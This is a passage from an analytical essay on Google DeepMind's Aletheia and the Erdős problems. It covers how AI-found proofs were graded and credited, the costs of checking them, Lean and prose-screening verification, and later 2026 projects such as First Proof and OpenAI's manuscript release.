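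Several AI systems could evidently solve these problems. Feng and colleagues report in the Aletheia paper that Deep Think, given the 13 problems without the Aletheia agent, solved 333, 397, 652 and 659. It failed on 591, where Aletheia had found a published theorem.

### Why the team waited

Feng and colleagues preferred to finish checking and present a complete picture rather than announce each result as soon as it was confirmed. They say they can prove from internal logs when Aletheia answered problem 397, but that they are "content to cede priority". They concluded from the episode that an open Erdős problem can have a completely elementary solution.

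By waiting, Feng and colleagues may have missed a more notable first. The earliest autonomous solution to an Erdős problem that Tao confirmed dates from 4 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Aletheia had answered problem 1051 about a month earlier. They call their result only "an early example" of an AI solving a slightly non-trivial open problem by itself.

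But if the team had announced all nine solutions it once believed were new, it would have had to withdraw five of them, soon after OpenAI's embarrassment over the same website.

The case for waiting is weaker where Aletheia had found a published solution, as it did for problems 705 and 992, because nobody needed to search for an earlier one. Reporting it to Bloom straight away could have saved other people from working on a solved problem. The team did speak up about problem 333, after someone else had claimed it. Feng and colleagues don't say whether they reported any of the others before January.

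### Publishing the failures

Tao advised emphasising the failure counts for the sake of transparency. Feng and colleagues connected his advice to the common claim that AI is "accelerating science", but they note that Tao wasn't discussing that claim.

Feng and colleagues count both the hours spent on wrong answers and the time spent searching the literature after a correct proof, in case the AI has reproduced another person's work. Comparing how fast an AI and a person complete a single task leaves out both. The researchers don't say whether AI speeds up science overall, but they are optimistic that the balance will improve.

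Tao has similarly complained that people rarely publish negative results from AI work on the Erdős problems, while positive ones go viral. According to The Decoder, a database of AI attempts at the problems built by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven shows a success rate of one to two percent, with the successes concentrated among the easier problems. Aletheia's 13 meaningfully correct answers to 700 problems give a rate of 1.9%, which is in that range, but its four apparently new solutions give only 0.6%. The Decoder doesn't say whether the database counts finding a published solution as a success, so it isn't clear which of Aletheia's two rates to compare.

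Complete counts of this kind are still uncommon. In the survey *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), including Tao, cite audits that found many evaluations of AI agents left out failed or crashed runs. Changing the reporting rules could alter the scores substantially. Jiang and colleagues want anyone who reports successes to give the total number of attempts as well.

In the Aletheia paper, Feng and colleagues also say that promoters of AI and, less obviously, mathematicians gain from exaggeration. Mathematicians get much more publicity when they overstate an AI's part in their own work. Such claims spread easily because few people can judge the mathematics.

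To make exaggeration harder, they propose rating every AI-assisted result on two scales. A letter gives the AI's share: H for primarily human work, C for collaboration and A for essentially autonomous work. A number from 0 to 4 gives the mathematical significance, from "negligible novelty" to "landmark breakthrough". They rate the solutions to Problems 652, 654 and 1040 as A0, the level of a contest question or a PhD student's exercise. They rate the solution to 1051 as A1, a new result that falls short of a research paper, and the general theorem developed from it as C2, publishable research by people and AI together.

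The numbers are modest, but the letter A gives Aletheia generous credit for autonomy. Checkers replaced a misquoted theorem in the answer to 652 and cut wrong answers to other parts of 654 and 1040, although Feng and colleagues justify the A by saying that people corrected only minor inaccuracies. Mathematicians also had to pick all four solutions out of 212 candidates. Jiang and colleagues argue that a single label such as "autonomous" hides this kind of work, and they prefer a history of what people did, including who chose the problem and who looked for earlier results.

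### Problem 935

The January paper counted five new solutions, and the fifth answered part of problem 935. The problem is about the powerful part of a whole number, which is what remains of its prime factorisation after removing every prime that appears only once. For example, 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, so its powerful part is 2³ × 3² = 72.

Erdős asked three questions about the powerful part of a product of k consecutive numbers starting at n. One was whether, for any ε > 0, the powerful part is always below n^(2+ε) once n is large enough. He thought this would be very difficult to prove. Another was whether, when k is at least 3, the powerful part divided by n^k tends to zero as n grows. Feng and colleagues note that a positive answer would follow from the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of a, b and a + b.

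Aletheia answered the remaining question, which was whether the powerful part of a product of three or more consecutive numbers can exceed every fixed multiple of n². It can. Three numbers are enough, since adding more to the product can't make its powerful part smaller. The argument uses a Pell equation, a type of equation with infinitely many whole-number solutions:

1. Take the solutions of x² − 8y² = 1. The first three are x = 3, y = 1; x = 17, y = 6; and x = 99, y = 35.
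2. Let n = 8y². Then n + 1 = x². Every prime factor of either number appears at least twice, so both numbers are equal to their own powerful parts.
3. The powerful part of n(n + 1)(n + 2) is therefore at least n(n + 1) times the powerful part of n + 2. Dividing by n² leaves more than the powerful part of n + 2.
4. It remains to make the powerful part of n + 2, which is x² + 1, as large as we like. For every prime p that leaves remainder 5 when divided by 8, some solution has x² + 1 divisible by p². There are infinitely many such primes, so the powerful part of n + 2 has no upper limit.

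With x = 99 and y = 35, the three numbers are 9,800, 9,801 and 9,802. The last is 2 × 13² × 29, so the powerful part of the product is more than 169 times n².

Most of the work is in step 4. The k-th solution (x, y) of the Pell equation satisfies x + y√8 = αᵏ, where α = 3 + √8 = (1 + √2)². For the chosen primes, 2 is not a square modulo p, so (1 + √2)ᵖ equals 1 − √2 modulo p. Multiplying both sides by 1 + √2 shows that (1 + √2)ᵖ⁺¹, which is α^((p+1)/2), equals −1 modulo p. Raising both sides to the power p then shows that α^(p(p+1)/2) equals −1 modulo p².

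This exponent is odd, so adding 1 gives an even number, 2k, and α²ᵏ equals −α modulo p². For the k-th solution, 4x² = α²ᵏ + 1/α²ᵏ + 2. Modulo p², the right-hand side is −(α + 1/α) + 2, which equals −4 because α + 1/α = 6, so x² + 1 is divisible by p². For p = 5, this gives the eighth solution, x = 665,857. Its square ends in 49, so x² + 1 ends in 50 and is divisible by 25.

The mathematicians found this proof correct and edited it only for length and notation. They write that the argument is "certainly well-known to experts" and at the level of a graduate student's exercise. They seem to have counted it as new because they had found no written answer to Erdős's exact question.

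### Van Doorn's comment

Within a week of the paper's appearance, Wouter van Doorn pointed out that problem 367 on Bloom's site, the source of the team's 700 problems, contains almost the same question. He had posted the same construction in a comment on that problem's page on 20 November 2025, 12 days before Aletheia started its sweep.

The team checked the logs of the attempt at 935 and found that Aletheia had not opened the page for 367. The comment was also too recent to be in the base model's training data. The team moved the answer to "independent rediscovery" and added a dated note to the paper on 5 February.

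For the other three rediscoveries, the earlier solutions had existed for years, so the model could have learned them in training. Here the dates rule that out for van Doorn's comment, but not for other sources. If experts know the argument well, it may appear in texts the model was trained on, which would also explain why van Doorn and Aletheia chose the same construction. Deep Think solved problem 935 without the agent, which is consistent with the argument being easy to find.

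It was right to credit van Doorn, even though a comment on a website only loosely fits the paper's definition, which refers to solutions "already in the literature". Feng and colleagues are less strict about problem 281. Neel Somani obtained a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro, and KoishiChan soon noticed that the answer follows almost immediately from an old theorem by Rogers. Later authors have rarely cited the theorem, and it may not be available online. By the paper's definition, this is also a rediscovery. The revised paper acknowledges the earlier solution but still lists 281 in its table of ten new results by AI systems. This is probably because the AI's proof differs from the known one, but the definition makes no exception for different proofs.

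### Which figures are current

The summary on the paper's arXiv page still gives five new solutions and eight known ones, but the revised paper gives four new and nine known. The Aletheia paper of 11 February is inconsistent about problem 935.

| Where the figures appear | New | Already known | Treatment of problem 935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős paper, first version (29 January) | 5 | 8 | New |
| Summary on the arXiv page | 5 | 8 | Not named |
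| Erdős paper, revised version (5 February) | 4 | 9 | Rediscovery |
| Aletheia paper (11 February), table of results | 4 | 9 | Rediscovery |
| Aletheia paper (11 February), main text | "4", but lists five problems | | Listed as new |

In the Aletheia paper, Feng and colleagues also include 935 among the solutions they rate A0, but a table of ratings a few pages earlier leaves it out. They presumably updated the tables and missed these two sentences. The other 12 results have the same labels in both papers.

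The revision of 5 February also added a note about this latest fall in the number of new solutions. Aletheia's proof for 935 is still valid, but it is no longer considered new. Other corrections involve mathematical errors. Jiang and colleagues describe how OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October 2026 because a shared sign error had invalidated a construction they all relied on. To keep track of such changes, Jiang and colleagues recommend judging a dated version of each claim together with its later corrections.

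In the Aletheia paper, Feng and colleagues conclude that "many open Erdős problems" stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were hard. In the summary of the revised Erdős paper, they say this only about the problems Aletheia resolved. The narrower claim is safer, because solving a few easy problems doesn't show how hard the others are, and Aletheia failed on nearly all of those others.

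### How people responded

Tao had recently set up a public wiki page to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that by 12 February the page showed AI systems had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October, mostly by finding published solutions. Tao saw a trade-off between how much an AI had done by itself and how hard or new the solution was. The fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly used standard techniques, and people often found a very similar result in the literature afterwards. Aletheia's answers to Problems 397 and 935 fit that description closely.

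Published counts of new AI solutions differed. Howlett writes of "at least two cases" in which a language model had produced an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human help, while the table by Feng and colleagues lists eight full solutions and two partial ones. Howlett also credits Gemini with finding the 1981 remark that answers problem 1089, but the team's own specialists found it.

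Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, whom the team thanks for advice, told Howlett that "certain corners of the Internet" had vastly overhyped every individual AI result. Carlo Pagano, who co-wrote the paper and started a joint position at Google DeepMind that week, said that the Erdős problems "are not great in some sense" as a test and wanted to see the same done with problems of broader interest. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought sceptics could also go too far, and considered it a mistake to call language models "just a search engine". The models had once or twice pointed Sutherland to a result that helped finish a proof.

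Lean users were divided in Asher's thread. Asher thought that attacking problems one at a time was the wrong approach, because it does little to build theory as a mathematician might. Franz Huschenbeth suspected "a publicity stunt". He argued that AI was still better at mathematics in prose than in Lean, so a company that wanted headlines would choose prose. The team did publicise its work, with posts on X by Thang Luong, but a company interested only in headlines would have had little reason to report 137 wrong answers alongside 13 right ones, or to rate three of its four new solutions as having negligible novelty.

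## What the checking cost, and how later projects in 2026 divided the work

Feng and colleagues counted Aletheia's failures but didn't report how many hours the mathematicians worked or what the project cost. The dates give only a rough idea of the effort. Aletheia finished on 9 December 2025, and the team posted its paper 51 days later, on 29 January 2026. The quick readers took about 12 of those days. The other 39, which included Christmas and New Year, had to cover the specialists' reading, the literature search, the consultations with outside experts and the writing.

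Feng and colleagues report computing use only in relative terms. Each of Aletheia's answers to the First Proof problems took more computing than its answer to problem 1051, and one took about ten times more than anything they had seen before.

According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, Tao complained in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that people who announce AI results often don't disclose how many attempts or how much computing they needed. He also found it unclear how much human guidance the systems had received.

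### Fifteen answers for each useful one

According to the published counts, the team graded 200 answers, or about 15 for each meaningfully correct one and 50 for each one that appeared to be new. Specialists studied only 27 candidates, or about two for each meaningfully correct answer and seven for each apparently new one, because non-specialists had already removed most of the failures.

These ratios don't measure how long the checking took. A reader may spot a bad gap in a proof in minutes, but a correct proof led to a literature search, which took the team longer than anything else. The four new results may well have taken more work than many of the 137 flawed answers combined.

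The dates limit how much time the quick readers could have spent. Even if all 18 mathematicians had worked on nothing else for those 12 days, they would have had 216 person-days for 212 candidates, or about one day per candidate. They almost certainly spent far less.

### Thirty referees for 39 answers

First Proof gives a better idea of how much work careful grading takes. Harvard University reports that the organisers had no funding or formal grading process for the first round, in February 2026, and found some of the answers nearly impossible to vet. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, told Howlett that an AI will come up with a solution "90 percent of the time" and sound confident about it.

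For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 expert referees, three for each of ten problems. They ran four AI systems themselves and collected 39 answers. They gave the systems animal names such as Ocelot and Badger to hide their identities, and sent each answer to two or three referees, who met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer.

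Thirty people worked for two days, or 60 person-days, which is about a day and a half per First Proof answer. At that rate, the Aletheia team would have needed about 325 person-days to grade all 212 candidates, but only about 42 for the 27 that reached the specialists. This explains why the team accepted a hurried first screening. Most of the 137 flawed answers probably received much less attention than a First Proof answer did.

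The First Proof referees also had a clearer rule for mistakes. An answer with a gap still passed, with minor revisions, if the referees were so confident that a knowledgeable mathematician could fix the gap that nobody would need to review the correction. Feng and colleagues allowed "minor inaccuracies" but didn't publish a comparable test. A rule like this would have given the five graders who disagreed about problem 1051 a more precise question to answer.

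They disagreed over the phrase "standard arguments", which the referees would have recognized. Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI answers tended to treat routine parts in great detail and skip over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to such arguments.

The organisers avoided most of the trouble with intent and novelty by taking each problem from a living mathematician who had solved it but hadn't published the proof. That mathematician could explain what the question meant. The organisers still dropped two candidate problems after trial runs showed that the answers followed quickly from published work. In the first round, the mathematician Martin Hairer had contributed a problem, forgetting that an archived copy of his website contained a partial proof.

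Using unpublished problems doesn't prevent uncredited borrowing, either. Problem 2 in the second round was a variation on a theorem that Richard Schwartz of Brown University had already published. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. Several answers copied his terms and labels without citing his paper. The organisers say this would have counted as plagiarism in a person's work, but they had told the referees not to fail a correct and comprehensible proof because of its citations.

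Refereeing on this scale requires funding as well as goodwill. First Proof gave each referee modest research funding, partly from donations by AI companies. Williams told Scientific American that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". *FrontierMath Erdős* adds that people must repeat the work for every new system.

### Letting Lean reject the failures

Google DeepMind's next large attempt on the Erdős problems used a different system, AlphaProof Nexus, which writes proofs in Lean so that a computer can reject invalid ones without anyone having to read them. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system resolved nine of 353 Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

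Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* describes the work that mathematicians still had to do. Gergely Bérczi identified suitable problems, validated the system's solutions and helped write versions of the proofs that people could read.

They also had to work out which problems the nine proofs had settled, because some of the 353 formal statements were parts or variants of the same problem. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, the nine solved statements belong to seven problems, and the proofs unambiguously resolved only four of them (26, 125, 152 and 846). The system settled two of the three parts of problem 12, and only a variant of problem 138.

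The seventh, problem 741, depended on the meaning of "density", which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to a set. Some sets have no density, because their share of the numbers up to N never settles on one value as N grows. Mathematicians then use the upper or lower density, the highest or lowest level that the share keeps returning to. AlphaProof Nexus disproved the statement for density itself and proved it for upper density, but the version for lower density remained open.

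The figure of a few hundred dollars should also be read with care. *h1* (2026), a paper on another system that writes Lean proofs, follows Tsoukalas and colleagues in reporting cost "conditional on success", which can hide many failures. For example, all 16 of h1's attempts at problem 125 timed out, so its cost for that problem is undefined, even though the attempts used computing time.

Epoch AI's benchmark shows how much failed attempts can add to the cost of a solution. Its 68 conjectures are in Lean, and in the main test each AI system gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. The best of five models, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, solved two, for $218 and $247. Epoch AI spent roughly $20,000 on the whole run, or about $10,000 per solution, which is more than 40 times the average cost of the two successful attempts.

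Further attempts with larger budgets raised the number of solved problems to five and the total cost to more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem. No single solution cost more than $1,384. The rest of the money went on failed attempts, including 172 at the other 63 problems.

If AlphaProof Nexus had cost $300 to run on each of its 353 statements, the total would have been about $106,000, or almost $12,000 for each of the nine it resolved. Tsoukalas and colleagues may have spent quite a different amount, and Bloom chose harder problems for Epoch AI. Still, the figures "a few hundred dollars" and "about $10,000" could come from systems with similar success rates.

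The failed attempts cost Epoch AI money but did not take up mathematicians' time, because a program called Comparator checked the proofs. An attempt counted only if Comparator confirmed that the AI had proved exactly the statement it was given, without changing a definition or assuming the result. The other attempts ran out of budget.

People did most of their work before the run. Contributors to Formal Conjectures, a public library of open problems in Lean, had already written 50 of the 68 statements. An AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. When a problem was vague, Bloom picked the question that seemed closest to its spirit, which was usually the hardest one. The $10,000 doesn't include this work or the time mathematicians will need to understand the solutions.

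### Screening proofs written in prose

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) introduced another way to reduce the reading besides Lean. Its system, OSVerify, uses language models to screen proofs written in ordinary prose. It aims to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while losing very few valid ones. The people who did the quick readings of Aletheia's answers faced the same trade-off.

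OSVerify separates the search for errors from the judgement of them:

1. One model splits the proof into two parts, splits those again, and looks for errors in the whole proof and in every part.
2. Another model examines each alleged error and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof.
3. OSVerify repeats these judgements and rejects the proof if they find any single error serious often enough.

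The separation helps because checking a specific complaint is easier than deciding whether a long proof is right. Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a simpler method in which a model judges the whole proof many times and the judgements count as votes. With both methods set to reject few valid proofs, OSVerify left people 46% fewer invalid proofs to read on average. After the researchers trained the second model for the task, the reduction rose to 57%.

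The gains were smaller on research problems. On a test set drawn from First Proof, with both methods allowed to lose up to 5% of valid proofs, voting rejected 36% of the invalid ones and OSVerify rejected 58%, or 62% with training. People would still have had to read about two in five of the invalid proofs. (Nie and colleagues deliberately used weak models, to imitate problems that are too hard for the model doing the checking.)

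They also give a formula for the amount of reading. Suppose that a share p of the answers is valid, and that the screen rejects a share r of the invalid answers and a share f of the valid ones. For each valid answer that gets through, people must read, on average,

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

answers. For Aletheia's 200 graded candidates, p is 63/200, or 0.315. Without another screen, r and f are both 0, and the formula gives about 3.2 answers for each valid one. With r = 0.58 and f = 0.05, it gives about 2. This is probably optimistic, because the 137 flawed answers had already got past Aletheia's own verifier and may be harder to catch than ordinary wrong proofs.

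To keep f low, someone must decide how much evidence of an error is enough to reject a proof. Nie and colleagues suggest setting that threshold using a small sample or similar problems. The sample must include valid proofs, which are scarce when the problems are open. A threshold that rejects 5% of the valid proofs on one set of problems could reject many more on another, and nobody would notice without reading the rejected answers.

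### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The Aletheia team graded its answers before publishing any. OpenAI did much less grading before it released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* says that an internal model produced them from about 4,000 attempted problems, and that about half were unverified at release. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

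OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because they shared a sign error, and revised 14 others within days. These 17 are 2.4% of the total, but that is weak evidence of the error rate, because few people could have read most of the manuscripts by then. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 of OpenAI's preprints and found mistakes in every one.

The release left much of the checking to other people. If 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, outsiders would have to read about 400 proofs in full. At First Proof's rate of a day and a half per answer, this would take about 600 person-days, and longer manuscripts would take more.

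It also left no individual accountable for the proofs, since the manuscripts name only OpenAI as the author. Feng and colleagues argue that people should write every mathematics paper, even when an AI has produced all the mathematics, because only people can be accountable for a proof and its attributions. That rule slows publication, since someone has to understand a proof well enough to take responsibility for it.

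### Would Lean have helped the Aletheia team?

Feng and colleagues write at the end of their paper that the project was hard because of faulty or misread questions, the search for earlier solutions, and the risk of copying without credit. They add that formal verification "cannot help with any of these difficulties". Later projects suggest that it can help with misread questions, but not with finding earlier solutions or avoiding uncredited copying.

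Most of the 50 answers to unintended questions came from terms with two accepted meanings. A Lean statement has to use one of them, so Aletheia could not have answered an easier problem by switching from additive to Dirichlet convolution. Somebody must still choose the right meaning, but only once, before the AI starts. Any system can then use the same statement in every later attempt, whereas reading 50 irrelevant proofs helps only with those proofs.

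The Aletheia team had rejected this idea, which was reasonable given 700 problems and only weeks to work. By May 2026, however, contributors to Formal Conjectures had written the 353 statements that AlphaProof Nexus used.

This table shows the possible savings, estimated from Aletheia's results. The Lean rows assume that an AI could translate every valid proof into Lean, which was unrealistic in December 2025.

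| Check applied before people read the answers | Answers to read | Meaningfully correct answers | Answers read for each meaningfully correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia's verifier only | 200 | 13 | 15 |
| OSVerify as well, at its First Proof error rates | about 117 | about 12 | 9 to 10 |
| Lean as well, with each question as Aletheia read it | 63 | 13 | 5 |
| Lean as well, with each question as Erdős meant it | 13 | 13 | 1 |

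Checking the proofs alone would have removed the 137 flawed answers, and getting the statements right would have removed the other 50. OSVerify could not have removed those 50, because it is meant to keep every valid proof.

Translating proofs into Lean has become more practical since the sweep, at least when there is a finished paper to work from. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an AI system that translated two research papers, including the one in which Barreto and colleagues generalised problem 1051. Translating that paper required 111 lemmas and theorems.

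Writing the statements in Lean first would not have corrected problem 75, because Bloom's site had accurately copied Erdős's faulty version and a Lean translation would have had the same fault. A formal proof can still help expose such errors. When a supposedly hard problem has a short Lean proof, readers can rule out a mistake in the argument and look for one in the statement. Mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus found that its agents were good at catching flawed formal statements, according to The Decoder.

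Problem 728 shows how people and Lean can share this work. On 4 January 2026, Barreto announced a Lean proof of one version of the problem, but the site's wording was vague and nobody was sure Erdős had meant this version. After further work with GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle proved another version on 6 January, as *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* recounts. People had to decide which version mattered and then search for earlier solutions.

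Lean does not help with the literature search. Epoch AI reduces the risk of overlooking an existing solution by using famous problems that many mathematicians have studied, but this depends on Bloom's choice of problems and would work equally well with proofs in prose. A perfect proof checker would have saved the people who quickly read Aletheia's answers a great deal of work, but most of the literature search would still have been necessary.

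### When proof checking is almost free

Maher Kallel, a consultant, and Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis think that easier proof checking will make this human work scarcer. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), they separate three questions: whether a proof is valid, whether its formal statement means what people think it means, and whether the result matters. A computer can answer only the first. To answer the second, it would need a formal version of the informal problem, and somebody would have to check that version against the original.

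Their argument about scarcity is simple arithmetic. The number of claims AI can produce is the budget divided by the cost per claim, and the number experts can judge is their available hours divided by the hours needed per claim. AI lowers the cost of producing claims without creating more experts, so unread claims pile up.

They support this with ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, all with proofs in Lean. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes, but the statements that people need to read take up only 55.6 kilobytes. The statements are still hard to judge because they rely on 218 definitions written for the project instead of ones from Lean's shared library. In its records, OpenAI lists the project as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents did the reviewing.

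One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about recovering certain infinite groups from algebras built from them. A critic claimed within a day that the groups OpenAI's model had constructed didn't satisfy a required condition. People were still arguing four weeks later, although the formal statement is only 223 lines long. Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem in May, when Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom and other mathematicians published a readable version on the same day.

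The example is weaker than they suggest. They report that the Lean statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean has already checked that the constructed groups satisfy the condition, and the critic's objection fails. A specialist would still need to confirm the other definitions, but the dispute lasted partly because people kept arguing about a point Lean could settle.

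Kallel and El Louadi also think that reading a proof line by line used to help check its statement, since readers had to understand what the proof was about. The Aletheia team's experience only partly supports this. Its mathematicians read the proofs for problem 75 closely enough to repair one of them, but still needed outside experts to see that the question was wrong.

Their proposals would make projects easier to compare. They want anyone who announces AI discoveries to report how many problems the system attempted, the total cost including failures, the hours people spent translating and reviewing statements, and who reviewed them. They also want journals to name the person who confirms that a formal statement matches the intended question, and to pay for this work where possible.
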